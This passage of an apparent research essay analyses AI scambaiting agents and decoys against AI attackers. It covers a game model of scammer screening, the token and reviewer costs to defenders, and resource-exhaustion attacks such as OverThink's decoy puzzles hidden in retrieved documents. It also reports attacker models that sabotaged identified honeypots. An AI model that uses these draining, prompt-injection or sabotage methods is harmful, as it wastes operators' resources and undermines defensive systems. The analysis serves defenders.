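hrbrmstr (2026) explains in the blog post *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that the models had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. They therefore knew there might be traps, but not where. Each model answered in a single step, without tools or memory, and apparently lost nothing by attacking a decoy, whereas a real attacker might lose its access. This difference could explain the conflict with Tracebit's finding about warnings, which hrbrmstr mentions and which Prinos and colleagues leave for further research.

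### Secrecy, variation and signatures

The case for relying on secrecy and variation is that an adversary can't filter out a text he has never seen, and finding a pattern takes more conversations than most scammers have with one defender's agents. Varied replies seem to help. In *Honeyval*, AI attackers could report a honeypot and leave. They reported those run by language models well under 40 per cent of the time in most cases, and simple rule-based ones far more often. Attackers who try to be safe also lose real opportunities by rejecting them.

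Some provocations need to work only once. In the experiment described in *Optional Traps* (2026), an alert from a decoy could get the attacker's access withdrawn within a few hundred milliseconds, so it hardly matters whether the attacker understands the trap afterwards. But the attacker has to touch the decoy first. One model bypassed optional decoys and reached a real leak, while a harmless AI program touched a decoy.

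Provocations fail more easily when they depend on the adversary's continued cooperation. *AgentLSD* (2026) found that three models attempting security challenges with decoys took the bait in 39 to 57 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-V4 typically left the decoy after about four steps and solved the challenge as often as when it had avoided the decoy. GPT-OSS 120B stayed for about 14 steps, and it succeeded in 28 per cent of runs when it took the bait and 65 per cent when it didn't. The failed-payment excuse also depends on continued cooperation, so a scammer who sees through it after the first account has lost little.

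The opposing argument is that every provocation becomes a signature adversaries can recognise, because defenders have to reuse it to make it worth building. New wording can get past a filter that looks for known phrases, but an agent that collects accounts must still ask for them, and adversaries can learn to recognise that request. Publication makes recognition easier. Mantis, Tracebit's texts and the tool behind *Cloak, Honey, Trap* are all public, and Tracebit expects its research to end up in models' training data.

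When defenders leave a decoy unchanged, others may recognise it, as happened with older honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet scan that identified 7,605 honeypots by sending a single packet of data, and 27 per cent of these had not been updated for 31 months. An attacker that recognises a decoy may also sabotage it. In their own experiment, the attacker had tools for sabotage, and its informed version chose to sabotage the honeypots it had identified in 655 of 663 cases. One of these attacks changed the information that a honeypot gave out afterwards, much as a scammer might feed a persona false accounts.

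These results show that attackers with a list of signs can recognise fixed decoys, but not that attackers can compile the list themselves, because researchers had already compiled it by studying the honeypots. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that comparatively little is known about how an AI attacker can tell whether a target is deceptive. The uninformed models in *Rouxii* recognised 19 per cent of the honeypots.

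The evidence from conversations is weaker still. Scammers have reportedly recognised Daisy and Lenny, but recognising a voice or a recording is easier than working out what an agent is trying to obtain. None of the scambaiting studies documents a scammer working that out by varying his replies. The idea that scammers could do so rests on reasoning rather than observed cases, as does the prediction that attackers will filter out context bombs.

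## A model of screening: when detection defeats the defence

A scammer seldom knows for certain whether he is talking to an agent, so after each message he has to decide whether to continue. Staying with an agent wastes his effort and may reveal a bank account, but if he drops a real victim, he loses her money. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) modelled this decision as a game between the two sides, drawing on an email deployment that three of them had analysed a year earlier.

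### The email deployment behind the model

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) examines five months of messages from a company's scambaiting system. The company had collected scammers' email addresses from spam honeypots and other sources, and it wrote to 2,638 of them under ten false identities. It wanted to identify the scammers' mule accounts, the bank accounts through which they collect victims' money. ChatGPT proposed every reply, and a person reviewed each one before it went out. For 120 days the reviewers sent the replies unedited. For another 34 days they could edit them, and they left 69 per cent unchanged. The results therefore describe a supervised agent.

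Of the 2,638 scammers, 1,285 (48.7 per cent) answered. About half of the addresses that did not answer were already dead. 466 scammers disclosed an account, which is 17.7 per cent of those contacted and about a third of those who answered. Siadati and colleagues put the rate among those who answered at 31.7 per cent, but 466 out of 1,285 is 36.3 per cent. Elsewhere they count 509 disclosures in 1,599 conversations, which gives about 32 per cent, so the figures may come from different versions of the data.

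Disclosure came after 10.3 messages on average, and half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days. Successful conversations averaged 23.4 messages and unsuccessful ones 6.9. Siadati and colleagues conclude that persistence drives success, but a scammer's belief that his victim is real may explain both why he stays longer and why he names an account.

The data do not show why the other scammers stopped writing. Some may have recognised the agent from phrases such as "let me know where to send the money", which recurred across many conversations. Siadati and colleagues warn that overusing templates may lead to early detection.

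### Why scammers avoid hopeless targets

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explained why a scammer should care so much about wasted conversations. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies costs hours of correspondence. Suppose that a wasted conversation costs C and a successful one brings a net gain of G. If a share d of the targets would eventually pay, pursuing all of them is profitable only when

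d > C / (G + C)

If a success is worth 99 wasted conversations, an attacker breaks even when one target in 100 pays. Herley uses "false positive" for a target who is pursued but never pays. The opposite error is mistaking a real victim for an agent.

When pursuing everyone loses money, the scammer has to select his targets, and more strictly as victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer can rank a random victim above a random non-victim 90 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of targets would pay, his most profitable strategy is to pursue 82 per cent of those victims. If only 1 per cent would pay, he should pursue 34 per cent of them, because looking for the rest would mean too many wasted conversations. The tenfold drop in victims therefore cuts the number he catches by a factor of 24. When victims are already very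 rare, a tenfold drop can cut that number by a factor of 1,000.

In an online collection of scam emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money. Herley argues that scammers use this story because most people find it ridiculous and don't reply, so the scammer doesn't waste time on people who would never have paid. He inferred this from the economics and did not ask any scammers.

He also suggested using the problem against them by adding plausible targets who will never pay. Defensive agents are such targets, but they have to be numerous compared with the people who reply. If 1,000 people answer a scam and 100 of them would pay, it takes 9,000 agents to lower the share of paying targets from 10 to 1 per cent.

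### A scam as a game

In the game designed by Satyam and colleagues, one scammer faces one correspondent, who is either a real victim or an agent. The scammer builds trust, sets the hook (for instance by alleging fraud on the victim's account), requests payment and finally reaches the disclosure stage, where he can name an account. The conversation may break down from there if he is suspicious, and he can abandon it at any stage.

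Each reply gives the scammer a signal, which is green if it fits a real victim, yellow if it is ambiguous and red if it looks suspicious.

| Signal | Probability from a real victim | Probability from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The scammer starts with a belief p, the probability that his correspondent is a real victim. After each signal he revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

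new p = P(signal | victim) × p / [P(signal | victim) × p + P(signal | agent) × (1 − p)]

Suppose that 30 per cent of his contacts are agents, so p starts at 0.70. Margaret, now writing by email, gives a vague answer that produces a yellow signal. His belief becomes

0.25 × 0.70 / (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.54

She then asks for a second account, which produces a red signal:

0.05 × 0.54 / (0.05 × 0.54 + 0.30 × 0.46) = 0.16

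Two red signals would have lowered his belief to 0.06. But one green signal after the yellow and the red would raise it from 0.16 to 0.40.

Satyam and colleagues wanted signals that each reveal little, so that the scammer has to keep talking to find out whether the victim is real. Their signals are stronger than that, since one red signal divides the odds that the victim is real by six. The scammer would still be wrong to leave at the first one, because about 40 per cent of real victims would produce at least one red signal within ten replies.

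Two parameters, each running from 0 to 1, represent the progress of the two sides. As detection capability, γ, rises, the signals become more revealing, with victims moving towards sending only green signals and agents towards sending only red ones. Mimicry quality, β, moves the agent's probabilities towards the victim's, and at β = 1 the two are identical. At γ = 0 the scammer still has the signals in the table above, although the paper sometimes describes him as blind.

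The next table repeats the example with one parameter changed at a time.

| | Belief after yellow | Belief after yellow and red |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Better mimicry (β = 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Better detection (γ = 0.25) | 0.54 | 0.08 |

The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| Event | Scammer | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn with an agent | −5 | +3 |
| Each turn with a real victim | 0 | no agent involved |
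| A victim pays | +100 | no agent involved |
| An agent obtains an account | 0 | +150 |
| The scammer walks away | −20 | 0 |

The scammer loses as much by walking away as by spending four more turns with an agent, so he often stays even when he is fairly sure he is talking to one. Within a single conversation, he loses nothing by giving account details to an agent.

A program then computes a strategy for each side by working backwards from the last possible turn. It alternately adjusts the two strategies until neither side can do better by changing its own, then uses them to simulate 2,000 conversations for each setting.

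Satyam and colleagues took the probability that a scammer answers at all from the email deployment, and tuned two parameters to it, the scammer's cost per turn and his penalty for walking away. The remaining parameters are assumptions, including every probability in the signal table. With 30 per cent agents, the simulated disclosure rate was 22.9 per cent, well below the 31.7 per cent reported from the field. Settings that came closer produced scammers who almost never walked away, although real scammers do. The two rates also have different denominators, because the field figure excludes scammers who never answered. Satyam and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence about incentives, not as forecasts.

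### How many agents it takes

As agents become more common, the simulated scammer starts each conversation more suspicious and leaves sooner. He abandons under 1 per cent of conversations when 5 per cent of his contacts are agents, and 77.6 per cent when 80 per cent are. Each agent therefore learns less, but the total learned rises at first because there are more agents.

| Agents among the scammer's contacts | Agents that obtain an account | Accounts obtained per 1,000 contacts |
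|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | about 20 |
| 10% | 39% | 39 |
| 30% | 23% | about 69 |
| 45% | 18% | 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | about 28 |

The number of accounts peaks when agents make up about 45 per cent of contacts, but scamming becomes unprofitable only when they make up between 55 and 60 per cent. A bank that wants accounts to block would therefore stop adding agents before scamming became unprofitable. Over most of the range, a real victim who gets into a conversation still pays about half the time, as before, and the scammer earns less only because he meets fewer real victims.

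The averages at the baseline provide a check on the break-even point. The scammer gains 52.92 per real victim and loses 32.33 per agent. If nobody changed their behaviour, he would break even when the share of agents, ρ, satisfied

52.92 × (1 − ρ) = 32.33 × ρ

which gives ρ = 0.62. This is Herley's inequality with G = 52.92 and C = 32.33.

The simulated threshold is a little lower, which is surprising because a scammer who can adapt should do at least as well as one who can't. This is probably because suspicion slows the scam down in this model. The chance of moving from building trust to setting the hook in a given turn falls from 82 per cent when the scammer's belief is 0.70 to 52 per cent when it is 0.42. A suspicious scammer in the model therefore has to spend more turns on everyone, whereas a real one could hurry.

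Reaching 58 per cent would take almost 1,400 agents for every 1,000 real people who get into a conversation with the scammer. Satyam and colleagues therefore think that serious economic damage requires many organisations to deploy agents together.

In the model, the scammer also knows exactly what share of his contacts are agents, whereas a real scammer can only guess. If he guesses too low, he stays in conversations too long and reveals more accounts. If he guesses too high, he drops people who would have paid. Exaggerated publicity about defensive agents might therefore protect some victims by itself.

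### Probing or keeping cover

An agent that has reached the later stages can probe for account details or keep behaving like a victim and wait. In the model, probing when the scammer is about to commit himself raises the chance of capturing the account from 30 to 85 per cent. But probing also raises the chance of a red signal from 30 to 52 per cent.

Satyam and colleagues compared an aggressive agent, which probes, with a conservative one, which never does.

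| Scammer's detection capability | Disclosure rate, aggressive agent | Disclosure rate, conservative agent |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 22.9% | 9.9% |
| γ = 0.25 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| γ = 1 | 3.9% | 3.4% |

A modest improvement in detection removes nearly all of the aggressive agent's advantage. The conservative agent loses little from the same improvement, but its advantage was small to begin with. As detection improves further, the aggressive agent probes in fewer of its turns, down from 12.8 per cent to 4.9 per cent.

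The size of the initial advantage is uncertain. In a separate comparison with what should be the same scammer, the aggressive agent obtained an account in 20.6 per cent of conversations and the conservative one in 14.2 per cent. Each rate comes from about 600 simulated conversations, so chance may explain differences of a point or two, but the gap between 9.9 and 14.2 per cent is rather large for that.

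The model probably exaggerates how suspicious probing looks, because the genuine victims in it never probe, whereas some actual victims ask whose name an account is in or whether there is another way to pay. Victims in the model can ask for payment instructions, but this counts as a sign of compliance. The distinction is useful to a defender because anyone about to send money has to ask where to send it, so the first request for an account reveals very little, unlike later ones. The agents in the email deployment mostly needed only the first request, but their weakness was that they worded it the same way each time.

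### Does an equal race favour the defender?

Satyam and colleagues conclude that the defender gains when both sides improve at the same pace, because the disclosure rate rises from 22.9 to 36.7 per cent as γ and β increase together. But the two sides do not improve equally. The paired values are γ = 0.10 with β = 0.25, γ = 0.25 with β = 0.5, and γ = 0.5 with β = 0.75, so the defender is ahead at every step.

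At the first step, mimicry has improved two and a half times as much as detection, but disclosure rises only from 22.9 to 23.3 per cent, well within sampling error. If γ were also raised to 0.25, so that detection improved as much as mimicry, disclosure would probably fall again.

The formulas for the signals allow a fairer comparison. At the baseline, a signal from an agent divides the scammer's odds that he has a real victim by an average of 1.9. This is the geometric mean over red signals, which lower the odds, and green signals, which raise them. A larger number means that the scammer detects the agent faster.

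| Mimicry β | Detection γ on the published path | Odds divided by | Detection γ equal to β | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

On the published path, agents become steadily harder to recognise. When the two parameters are kept equal, agents become slightly easier to recognise at first, and are clearly harder to recognise than at the start only when both parameters reach 0.75. By this measure, neither side gains much over most of the range when the parameters rise together. The calculation leaves out the extra red signals caused by probing and does not recompute either side's strategy.

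It also applies the mimicry formula after the detection formula. The simulations must have used the same order, because disclosure at γ = 1 rises from 2.4 per cent without mimicry to 8.7 per cent at β = 0.5. In the opposite order, every agent would send only red signals at γ = 1, however good its mimicry.

The result depends heavily on whether mimicry or detection comes last. If mimicry comes last, the defender closes a fixed share of whatever gap the scammer has found, even one the defender doesn't know about. If detection came last, equal values would favour the scammer at every step. Real cases probably fall between the two. Persona prompts, for instance, fooled human judges but not GPTZero.

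The two parameters also do not share a unit. A step of 0.25 in mimicry might take a defender years of work, while the same step in detection might only require a scammer to buy a cheap subscription, or the reverse. The simulations do support the narrower claim that an agent loses most of its value if it stops improving while scammers get better at detection. Without any mimicry, disclosure falls from 22.9 per cent at γ = 0 to about 11 per cent at γ = 0.25 and 2.4 per cent at γ = 1.

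### What detection is worth to the scammer

Better detection hardly changes the simulated scammer's profit. As γ goes from 0 to 1, the disclosure rate drops by nine tenths, but his profit per conversation falls only from 14.81 to 13.28. Satyam and colleagues infer that the race affects the intelligence the defender gathers much more than the scammer's earnings. The profit figures need some caution, since the paper gives the baseline profit as 28.03 in one place and 14.81 in another, for what appear to be the same settings.

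The result follows largely from the payoffs. A scammer who recognises an agent still loses 20 by leaving, and he gains nothing by keeping his account secret, because losing it carries no penalty. Accounts do matter in the longer campaigns that Satyam and colleagues also simulated, where the scammer begins with 50, must retire each one that an agent obtains, and must stop when none are left.

Profit per account lost is therefore a better measure of his success. With 30 per cent agents and a disclosure rate of 22.9 per cent, he loses an account about every 15 conversations and earns roughly 216 from each account. At a disclosure rate of 2.4 per cent, an account lasts about 139 conversations and earns him roughly 1,840. If the supply of accounts limits him, perfect detection multiplies his income by more than eight.

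The same measure reverses a finding about scammers' temperaments. Satyam and colleagues compared three scammers facing the aggressive agent: a cautious one, who leaves at the first bad signs; the baseline scammer; and a persistent one, who tolerates many more.

| Scammer | Agents that obtain an account | Profit per conversation | Profit per account lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9.9% | 21.95 | about 710 |
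| Baseline | 20.6% | 29.86 | about 515 |
| Persistent | 33.1% | 31.72 | about 327 |

Caution benefits the scammer over the life of an account, even though it seems a disadvantage in any single conversation because the scammer drops real victims along with agents. How much this matters in practice depends on how easily scammers can replace their accounts, and in the model they cannot replace any.

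Satyam and colleagues also used the campaigns to examine what happens when scammers expand. They made the scammer eight times faster, cut his cost per turn to an eighth, or spread the same number of agents over eight times as many contacts.

| Change | Conversations before the accounts run out | Profit per conversation | Profit per account lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, before | 681 | 23.8 | 324 |
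| Speed, eight times faster | 672 | 23.7 | 319 |
| Cost per turn, before | 758 | 29.3 | 444 |
| Cost per turn, eight times cheaper | 543 | 40.1 | 435 |
| Contacts, before | 1,077 | 27.3 | 588 |
| Contacts, eight times as many | 3,934 | 51.8 | 4,076 |

The three "before" rows should describe the same campaign, so the spread between them indicates how noisy the simulation is. Only the last change is too large to be noise. A scammer who reaches more people without meeting more agents gains a great deal, so defenders have a reason to add agents as scams grow.

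The more topical case is one in which conversations take fewer resources to run. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted that language models would let one scammer run hundreds or thousands of cons at once. A scammer who uses almost no resources on each turn has little reason to screen anyone. In the simulation, he stopped abandoning conversations, and agents obtained an account from him in 32.1 per cent of them, up from 21.8 per cent. He gained more per conversation but ran out of accounts sooner, which offset the gain.

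An automated scammer is therefore a good source of accounts but a poor target for time-wasting. If his loss per agent fell from 32.33 to an eighth of that, the break-even point under Herley's inequality would rise from 62 to 93 per cent agents. The model leaves out the defender's own costs.

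## What a fruitless conversation costs the defender

In the game designed by Satyam and colleagues, the defender earns three points for every turn an agent spends with a scammer, with no deduction for the cost of the turn. In practice, the operator pays for every reply, and each reply tends to cost more than the last, so an adversary who has recognised an agent can do some damage just by continuing to talk.

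### Why each reply costs more than the last

For each of Margaret's replies, the software resends the system prompt and the whole conversation. Suppose that the system prompt has s tokens, each of the scammer's messages a tokens and each of Margaret's replies b tokens. Before writing reply number k, the model reads the prompt, k messages and k − 1 earlier replies. Over n turns, each consisting of one message and one reply, the input adds up to

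ns + an(n + 1)/2 + bn(n − 1)/2

tokens. The cost of rereading the prompt grows in proportion to the number of turns, but the cost of rereading the conversation grows with its square.

In the email deployment that Siadati and colleagues analysed, scammers' messages averaged 632 characters and the defender's averaged 152. At about four characters per token, a is roughly 150 and b is roughly 40. The table assumes a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a price of 0.60 dollars per million input tokens, the list price Spokoyny and colleagues give for one of CHATTERBOX's models.

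| Turns | Tokens per scammer message | Input tokens | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 150 | 19,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 150 | 1.16 million | 0.69 |
| 200 | 150 | 4.21 million | 2.53 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 7.97 million | 4.78 |

Email conversations in which the scammer answered averaged about seven turns. The prompt and text of the 100-turn conversation come to 21,000 tokens, so the model processes each token about 55 times on average. Writing the replies adds just one cent.

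An adversary who pastes in ten times as much text per message achieves an amplification factor of 6.9 with almost no effort. Messages crafted to make the model write or reason at length can raise the factor further.

Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, measured this growth in the laboratory with the roles reversed, to help defenders drain scammers' models. As a baseline, they sent a small model 50 generic requests to continue and kept the full history. This used about 1.31 million tokens, 2,444 times as many as a single answer to one message. That total covers 50 rounds, so the average round used about 49 times as many tokens as the single answer. In a related run, in which the model kept rewriting its own work, every request from the fifteenth round onwards filled the context window of 32,768 tokens. Once the window is full, token use per reply stops rising but stays at the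 maximum.

### What caching saves

Most of this rereading repeats calculations the provider has already done. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results for the beginning of a request, reuses them if a later request starts with exactly the same text, and charges less for the reused tokens. Chats suit caching well because each request repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end.

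At its busiest, CHATTERBOX used 289 input tokens and 3.2 output tokens per second. Sustaining that rate would cost a little over 15 dollars a day at list prices, but Spokoyny and colleagues paid 72.61 dollars for a month, or about 2.40 a day. If that month was typical, the language model cost about 21 cents for each of the 568 scammers the system engaged in seven weeks.

Spokoyny and colleagues attribute the saving to caching, but caching probably does not explain the whole gap. Fireworks AI's *Serverless Pricing*, a price list from CHATTERBOX's provider stored in May 2026, gives a price of 60 cents per million input tokens for a later Kimi model, or 10 cents if they are cached. Even if every input token had received that discount, a day at the peak rate would have cost about 3.20 dollars. Some of the gap must come from comparing a peak with a monthly average.

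The next table shows what the input alone would cost for the 100-turn conversation at May and June 2026 prices, if every repeated token got the discount. The Claude prices come from Anthropic, which charges extra for storing text in the cache.

| Model | Short messages, no caching | Short messages, cached | Long messages, no caching | Long messages, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
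| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 4.46 | 2.28 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 4.78 | 0.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.56 | 1.40 | 79.73 | 9.77 |

All amounts are in dollars. The choice of model affects the cost much more than caching does, although caching discounts have since grown. By September 2026, Anthropic charged a fortieth of the normal input price for cached text on Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI advertised discounts of up to 95 per cent.

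An adversary who replies slowly can deprive the defender of these discounts. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at extra cost, and each use renews the five minutes. Google's *Context caching in Firebase AI Logic* advises developers to send similar requests close together. The scammers in the email deployment took a median of 200 minutes to reply. Only about 14 per cent of their replies arrived within five minutes, and at most 43 per cent within an hour. For the Kimi model, losing the cache makes the input for the 100-turn conversation more than five times as expensive, even if the scammer writes nothing more. The agent's own delays, which make it look human, have the same effect.

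The order of the text matters too. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that, to qualify, a request must begin with at least 1,024 tokens that exactly match an earlier request. CHATTERBOX put the current time at the end of each request, after the conversation. Putting it at the top would have changed the beginning of every request and prevented reuse of the text after it.

Puppeteer kept its requests short by sending only the last eight turns. On the Kimi model, this would reduce the cost of the 100-turn conversation to about 21 cents without caching. With caching, the shortened conversation costs about 11 cents and the full one about 13. The difference is small because dropping old turns changes the text after the system prompt with every reply, so only the prompt qualifies for the caching discount. Dropping turns therefore saves a lot of money when an adversary replies too slowly for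 caching to work, but very little when it replies quickly.

### Reviewers, phone numbers and false leads

The input for the whole five-month email deployment would have cost less than 20 dollars at 0.60 dollars per million tokens, even without caching, again assuming a 2,000-token prompt. But a person had to review the agent's messages, including about 6,800 replies after the opening emails. If each reply took half a minute to review, that would be 57 hours, or 1,140 dollars at 20 dollars an hour.

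An adversary could deliberately take up reviewers' time. CHATTERBOX required ten approvals at the start of a conversation and another check after every ten further messages. On that schedule, a thousand hostile conversations of 100 messages each would require about 19,000 checks. At half a minute each, the checks would take 158 hours, while the tokens would cost about 690 dollars without caching. Requests for a selfie or a move to another app also needed an extra confirmation, so even a very short message could create work for a person.

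Phone numbers and personas can also run out. CHATTERBOX's 37 personas shared eight WhatsApp accounts, with personas of the same first name using the same account. Each account needed a phone number, and the team wanted to limit the number of phones and SIM cards. If scammers reported an account and got it banned, several personas could lose WhatsApp at once. The email deployment had ten identities for 2,638 scammers, so exposing a single identity could compromise more than 260 conversations on average.

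In the screening game, by contrast, the defender starts with 1,000 email identities and the scammer with 50 bank accounts. The scammer ran out first in all 16 simulated campaigns that tested the effects of expansion. Satyam and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from their assumption that identities are cheap and plentiful. That assumption may be reasonable for email addresses but is much less so for accounts that require a phone number.

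Pictures and recordings require additional models, and CHATTERBOX used one to describe images and another to transcribe speech. It processed only the first frame of each video and limited descriptions to two sentences, so a long video added no more text than a photograph. A long voice message costs more because its transcript becomes part of the history. An hour of speech comes to roughly 12,000 tokens, which the model would process again before every reply unless the software shortened the transcript.

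Analysts lose time checking false bank accounts. The email deployment obtained 466 accounts in 154 days, or about three a day. If checking one takes 20 minutes, this is an hour's work a day. An adversary who ran 100 automated conversations a day and gave a false account in each would add 33 hours of checking a day, enough work for more than four full-time analysts. Only about 3 per cent of the accounts in the analysts' queue would then be genuine.

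For an agent that gathers information, analysts' time is probably the scarcest of these resources, because an operator can buy more tokens or switch to a cheaper model immediately but cannot train another analyst as quickly. If analysts checked the agent's findings less carefully, a bank would be more likely to block an innocent customer's account. An agent that only wastes scammers' time has no findings to check, so its limits are more likely to be phone numbers and computing costs.

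### When the scammer is also a program

Wasting a human scammer's time can cost the defender much less than it costs the scam operation. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, cites a report that trafficking victims forced to run scams in Myanmar receive the equivalent of 2.13 dollars an hour. If writing a message takes two minutes, 100 messages cost the scam operation 7.10 dollars in wages, while the defender pays 69 cents for input without caching. Scammers are aware of this cost. In one CHATTERBOX conversation, a scammer remarked in Nigerian slang that wasting time on someone costs money.

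The trade changes greatly when a program writes the scammer's messages. *Tailored Truths* estimates that a language model can conduct a persuasive debate for less than half a cent, about 119 times more cheaply than workers on that wage. A scam differs from a debate, but the conversation formula suggests a similar drop in the scammer's cost. The scammer's model also has to reprocess the conversation history, so if both sides use the same model and prompts of the same length, their costs are almost exactly equal.

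| Author of the scammer's 100 messages | Cost to the scammer | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Person paid 2.13 dollars an hour | 7.10 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Fixed script without a language model | almost nothing | 0.71 |

These amounts are in dollars, include output and assume no caching. The defender uses Kimi K2.5 in every row. Using a better model to be more convincing makes the comparison worse for the defender. With Claude Fable 5, the same conversation would cost nearly 12 dollars, more than the human scammer's wages.

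Xing and colleagues propose using this dependence on tokens against automated scammers. The idea is sound in principle, since a scammer's program that rereads a long history has the same weakness as Margaret, but they tested it only on workflows they had built themselves, using a small model on one graphics card. A scammer's program might not act on the defender's requests, and the defender would still pay for its own side of the conversation.

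### Programs that answer each other

Two programs that each reply to every message can keep a conversation going indefinitely. Email had this problem long before language models. Moore (2004) warned of mail loops in *Automatic E-Mail Responses*, a technical standard for programs such as holiday autoresponders. A loop can start when one program's automatic reply triggers a reply from another program, which the first then answers. In the worse case, known as "sorcerer's apprentice" mode, each message triggers several more, so the traffic multiplies.

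In December 2023, researchers at the German security centre CISPA warned software vendors that an attacker could start such loops between basic internet services. Their *Loop DoS* describes how one error message with a forged sender address can make two faulty file servers send each other error messages endlessly, and even the attacker cannot stop them. The researchers estimated that 300,000 internet hosts were vulnerable, but knew of no attack that had used the method.

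A loop between two chat agents would be much slower, but each reply would cost more than the last until the context window was full. If the agents completed one turn every two minutes, with messages of the same lengths as before, the defender's model would read about 51 million tokens in a day, or 720 turns. At Kimi K2.5's prices, this would cost about $30, or $5 with caching. By comparison, CHATTERBOX's language model cost about $2.40 a day for all its conversations.

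CHATTERBOX never wrote again to a scammer who had stopped replying. This protects people who want to be left alone, but it does not prevent a loop with another program, because every reply from that program counts as permission to continue. The regular human checks could end such a loop, but this would take a reviewer's time.

Language models do not reliably end such an exchange themselves. In a preliminary test, Xing and colleagues gave their model cooperative instructions but no explicit way to signal that it had finished, and it continued for at least 50 rounds. With an agreed closing phrase, it stopped within two rounds on average. A scambaiting agent is even less likely to stop, since it is usually instructed to keep the other side talking.

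### Putting a price on each turn

The missing cost in the screening game matters most when the scammer is automated. Satyam and colleagues cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth but left the defender's credit at three points. If the credit represents harm to the scammer, it should also fall to an eighth, or 0.375 points.

The defender's score for an average conversation with an agent is roughly the credit per turn times the number of turns, plus 150 points times the share of agents that obtain an account. The table uses the published averages of 9.9 turns and 21.8 per cent for the original scammer, and 13.4 turns and 32.1 per cent for the scammer with lower costs.

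| Scoring | Original scammer | Scammer with an eighth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three points per turn, no price | 62.4 | 88.4 |
| Credit falls with the scammer's cost | 62.4 | 53.2 |
| Same, with a price of one point per turn | 52.5 | 39.8 |
| Same, with a price of four points per turn | 22.8 | −0.4 |

Under the original scoring, the scammer's automation seems to help the defender considerably. If the credit is reduced in line with the scammer's cost, automation leaves the defender worse off, even though agents obtain more accounts. This calculation leaves out the game's discount for later turns and any change in either side's strategy. It also uses the average length of all conversations, because Satyam and colleagues do not report a separate figure for agents.

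Tokens alone probably cost less than one point per turn. If a bank would pay 150 dollars for a genuine account, one point is worth one dollar. A turn in the 100-turn conversation costs less than one cent on Kimi K2.5, and half a minute of human review costs about 17 cents. A defender who regularly obtains genuine accounts can easily afford both.

The calculation changes if the adversary never reveals a genuine account. In the game, a scammer who talks for the maximum of 25 turns and reveals nothing still earns the defender 75 points before discounting, half the value of an account. In reality, if the scammer is a cheap program, the defender gains almost nothing and has to pay for the tokens and the reviewer. The game also counts every account as genuine, so a false one earns the defender 150 points, when in reality it would waste an analyst's time.

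Adding a per-turn penalty to the game would also require letting the agent end the conversation. Currently only the scammer can do that, and the agent can only choose among replies, such as asking for clarification or apologising. The agent should then leave once the expected value of continuing falls below the penalty, and a scammer who knew this could try to appear just promising enough to keep it talking.

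### Little sign of deliberate draining

Neither Siadati and colleagues nor Spokoyny and colleagues reports a case of an adversary deliberately exhausting a defensive agent's resources. Neither group set out to look for one, and a scammer trying to raise the defender's costs could look much like one who was merely patient. The longest email conversation had 206 messages over 56 days, and its input would have cost about 73 cents under the same assumptions as before.

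Most scammers also have little reason to drain the defender's budget. A scammer who recognises an agent gains nothing from its operator's bill and can move on to someone else. Draining makes more sense for a large operation that loses many accounts to the same defender and can automate the conversations. Such an operation would probably do more damage by flooding the analysts with false accounts than by running up the token bill.

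## Attacks that multiply the work done per message

A long conversation raises the defender's costs only gradually. Some attacks raise them much more with a single message, by making a model write, reason or use tools for far longer than the message seems to need, or by making its safety filter run for far longer.

A language model generates a reply one token at a time until it produces an end token or reaches a limit set by the operator. Each additional token needs another pass through the model, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the output.

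The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) sorts attacks by what keeps the model generating text. In "overthinking", the model is still working on its task and would eventually stop, but it does far more work than the task requires. In "unbounded drift", the task no longer controls the output, and the model may repeat itself until something cuts it off. A program that looks for repetition can therefore catch some cases of drift but will usually miss overthinking.

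### From sponge examples to decoy puzzles

Zhang and colleagues trace these attacks to sponge examples (2021), inputs designed to make a neural network use much more energy than normal. By 2022, researchers had found that small changes to a sentence could delay a translation program's end marker, so that the translation ran on towards its maximum length. Engorgio, first posted in late 2024, searched for prompts that made a large language model unlikely to produce its end marker. The search needed access to the model's internals, so it worked only on models the attacker could run himself.

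Simply asking for a very long answer did not work well when *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) tested 125 such requests. The models either refused or stopped at a limited length.

Two attacks from 2025 are closer to what a scammer could attempt, because neither needs the model's internals. *Crabs* reports response times more than 250 times longer when the model is given automatically generated prompts that branch into many sub-questions. OverThink hides a decoy puzzle in a document that the model retrieves. The model works on the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the original question, usually correctly, so the user may notice only a delay.

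### Visible output

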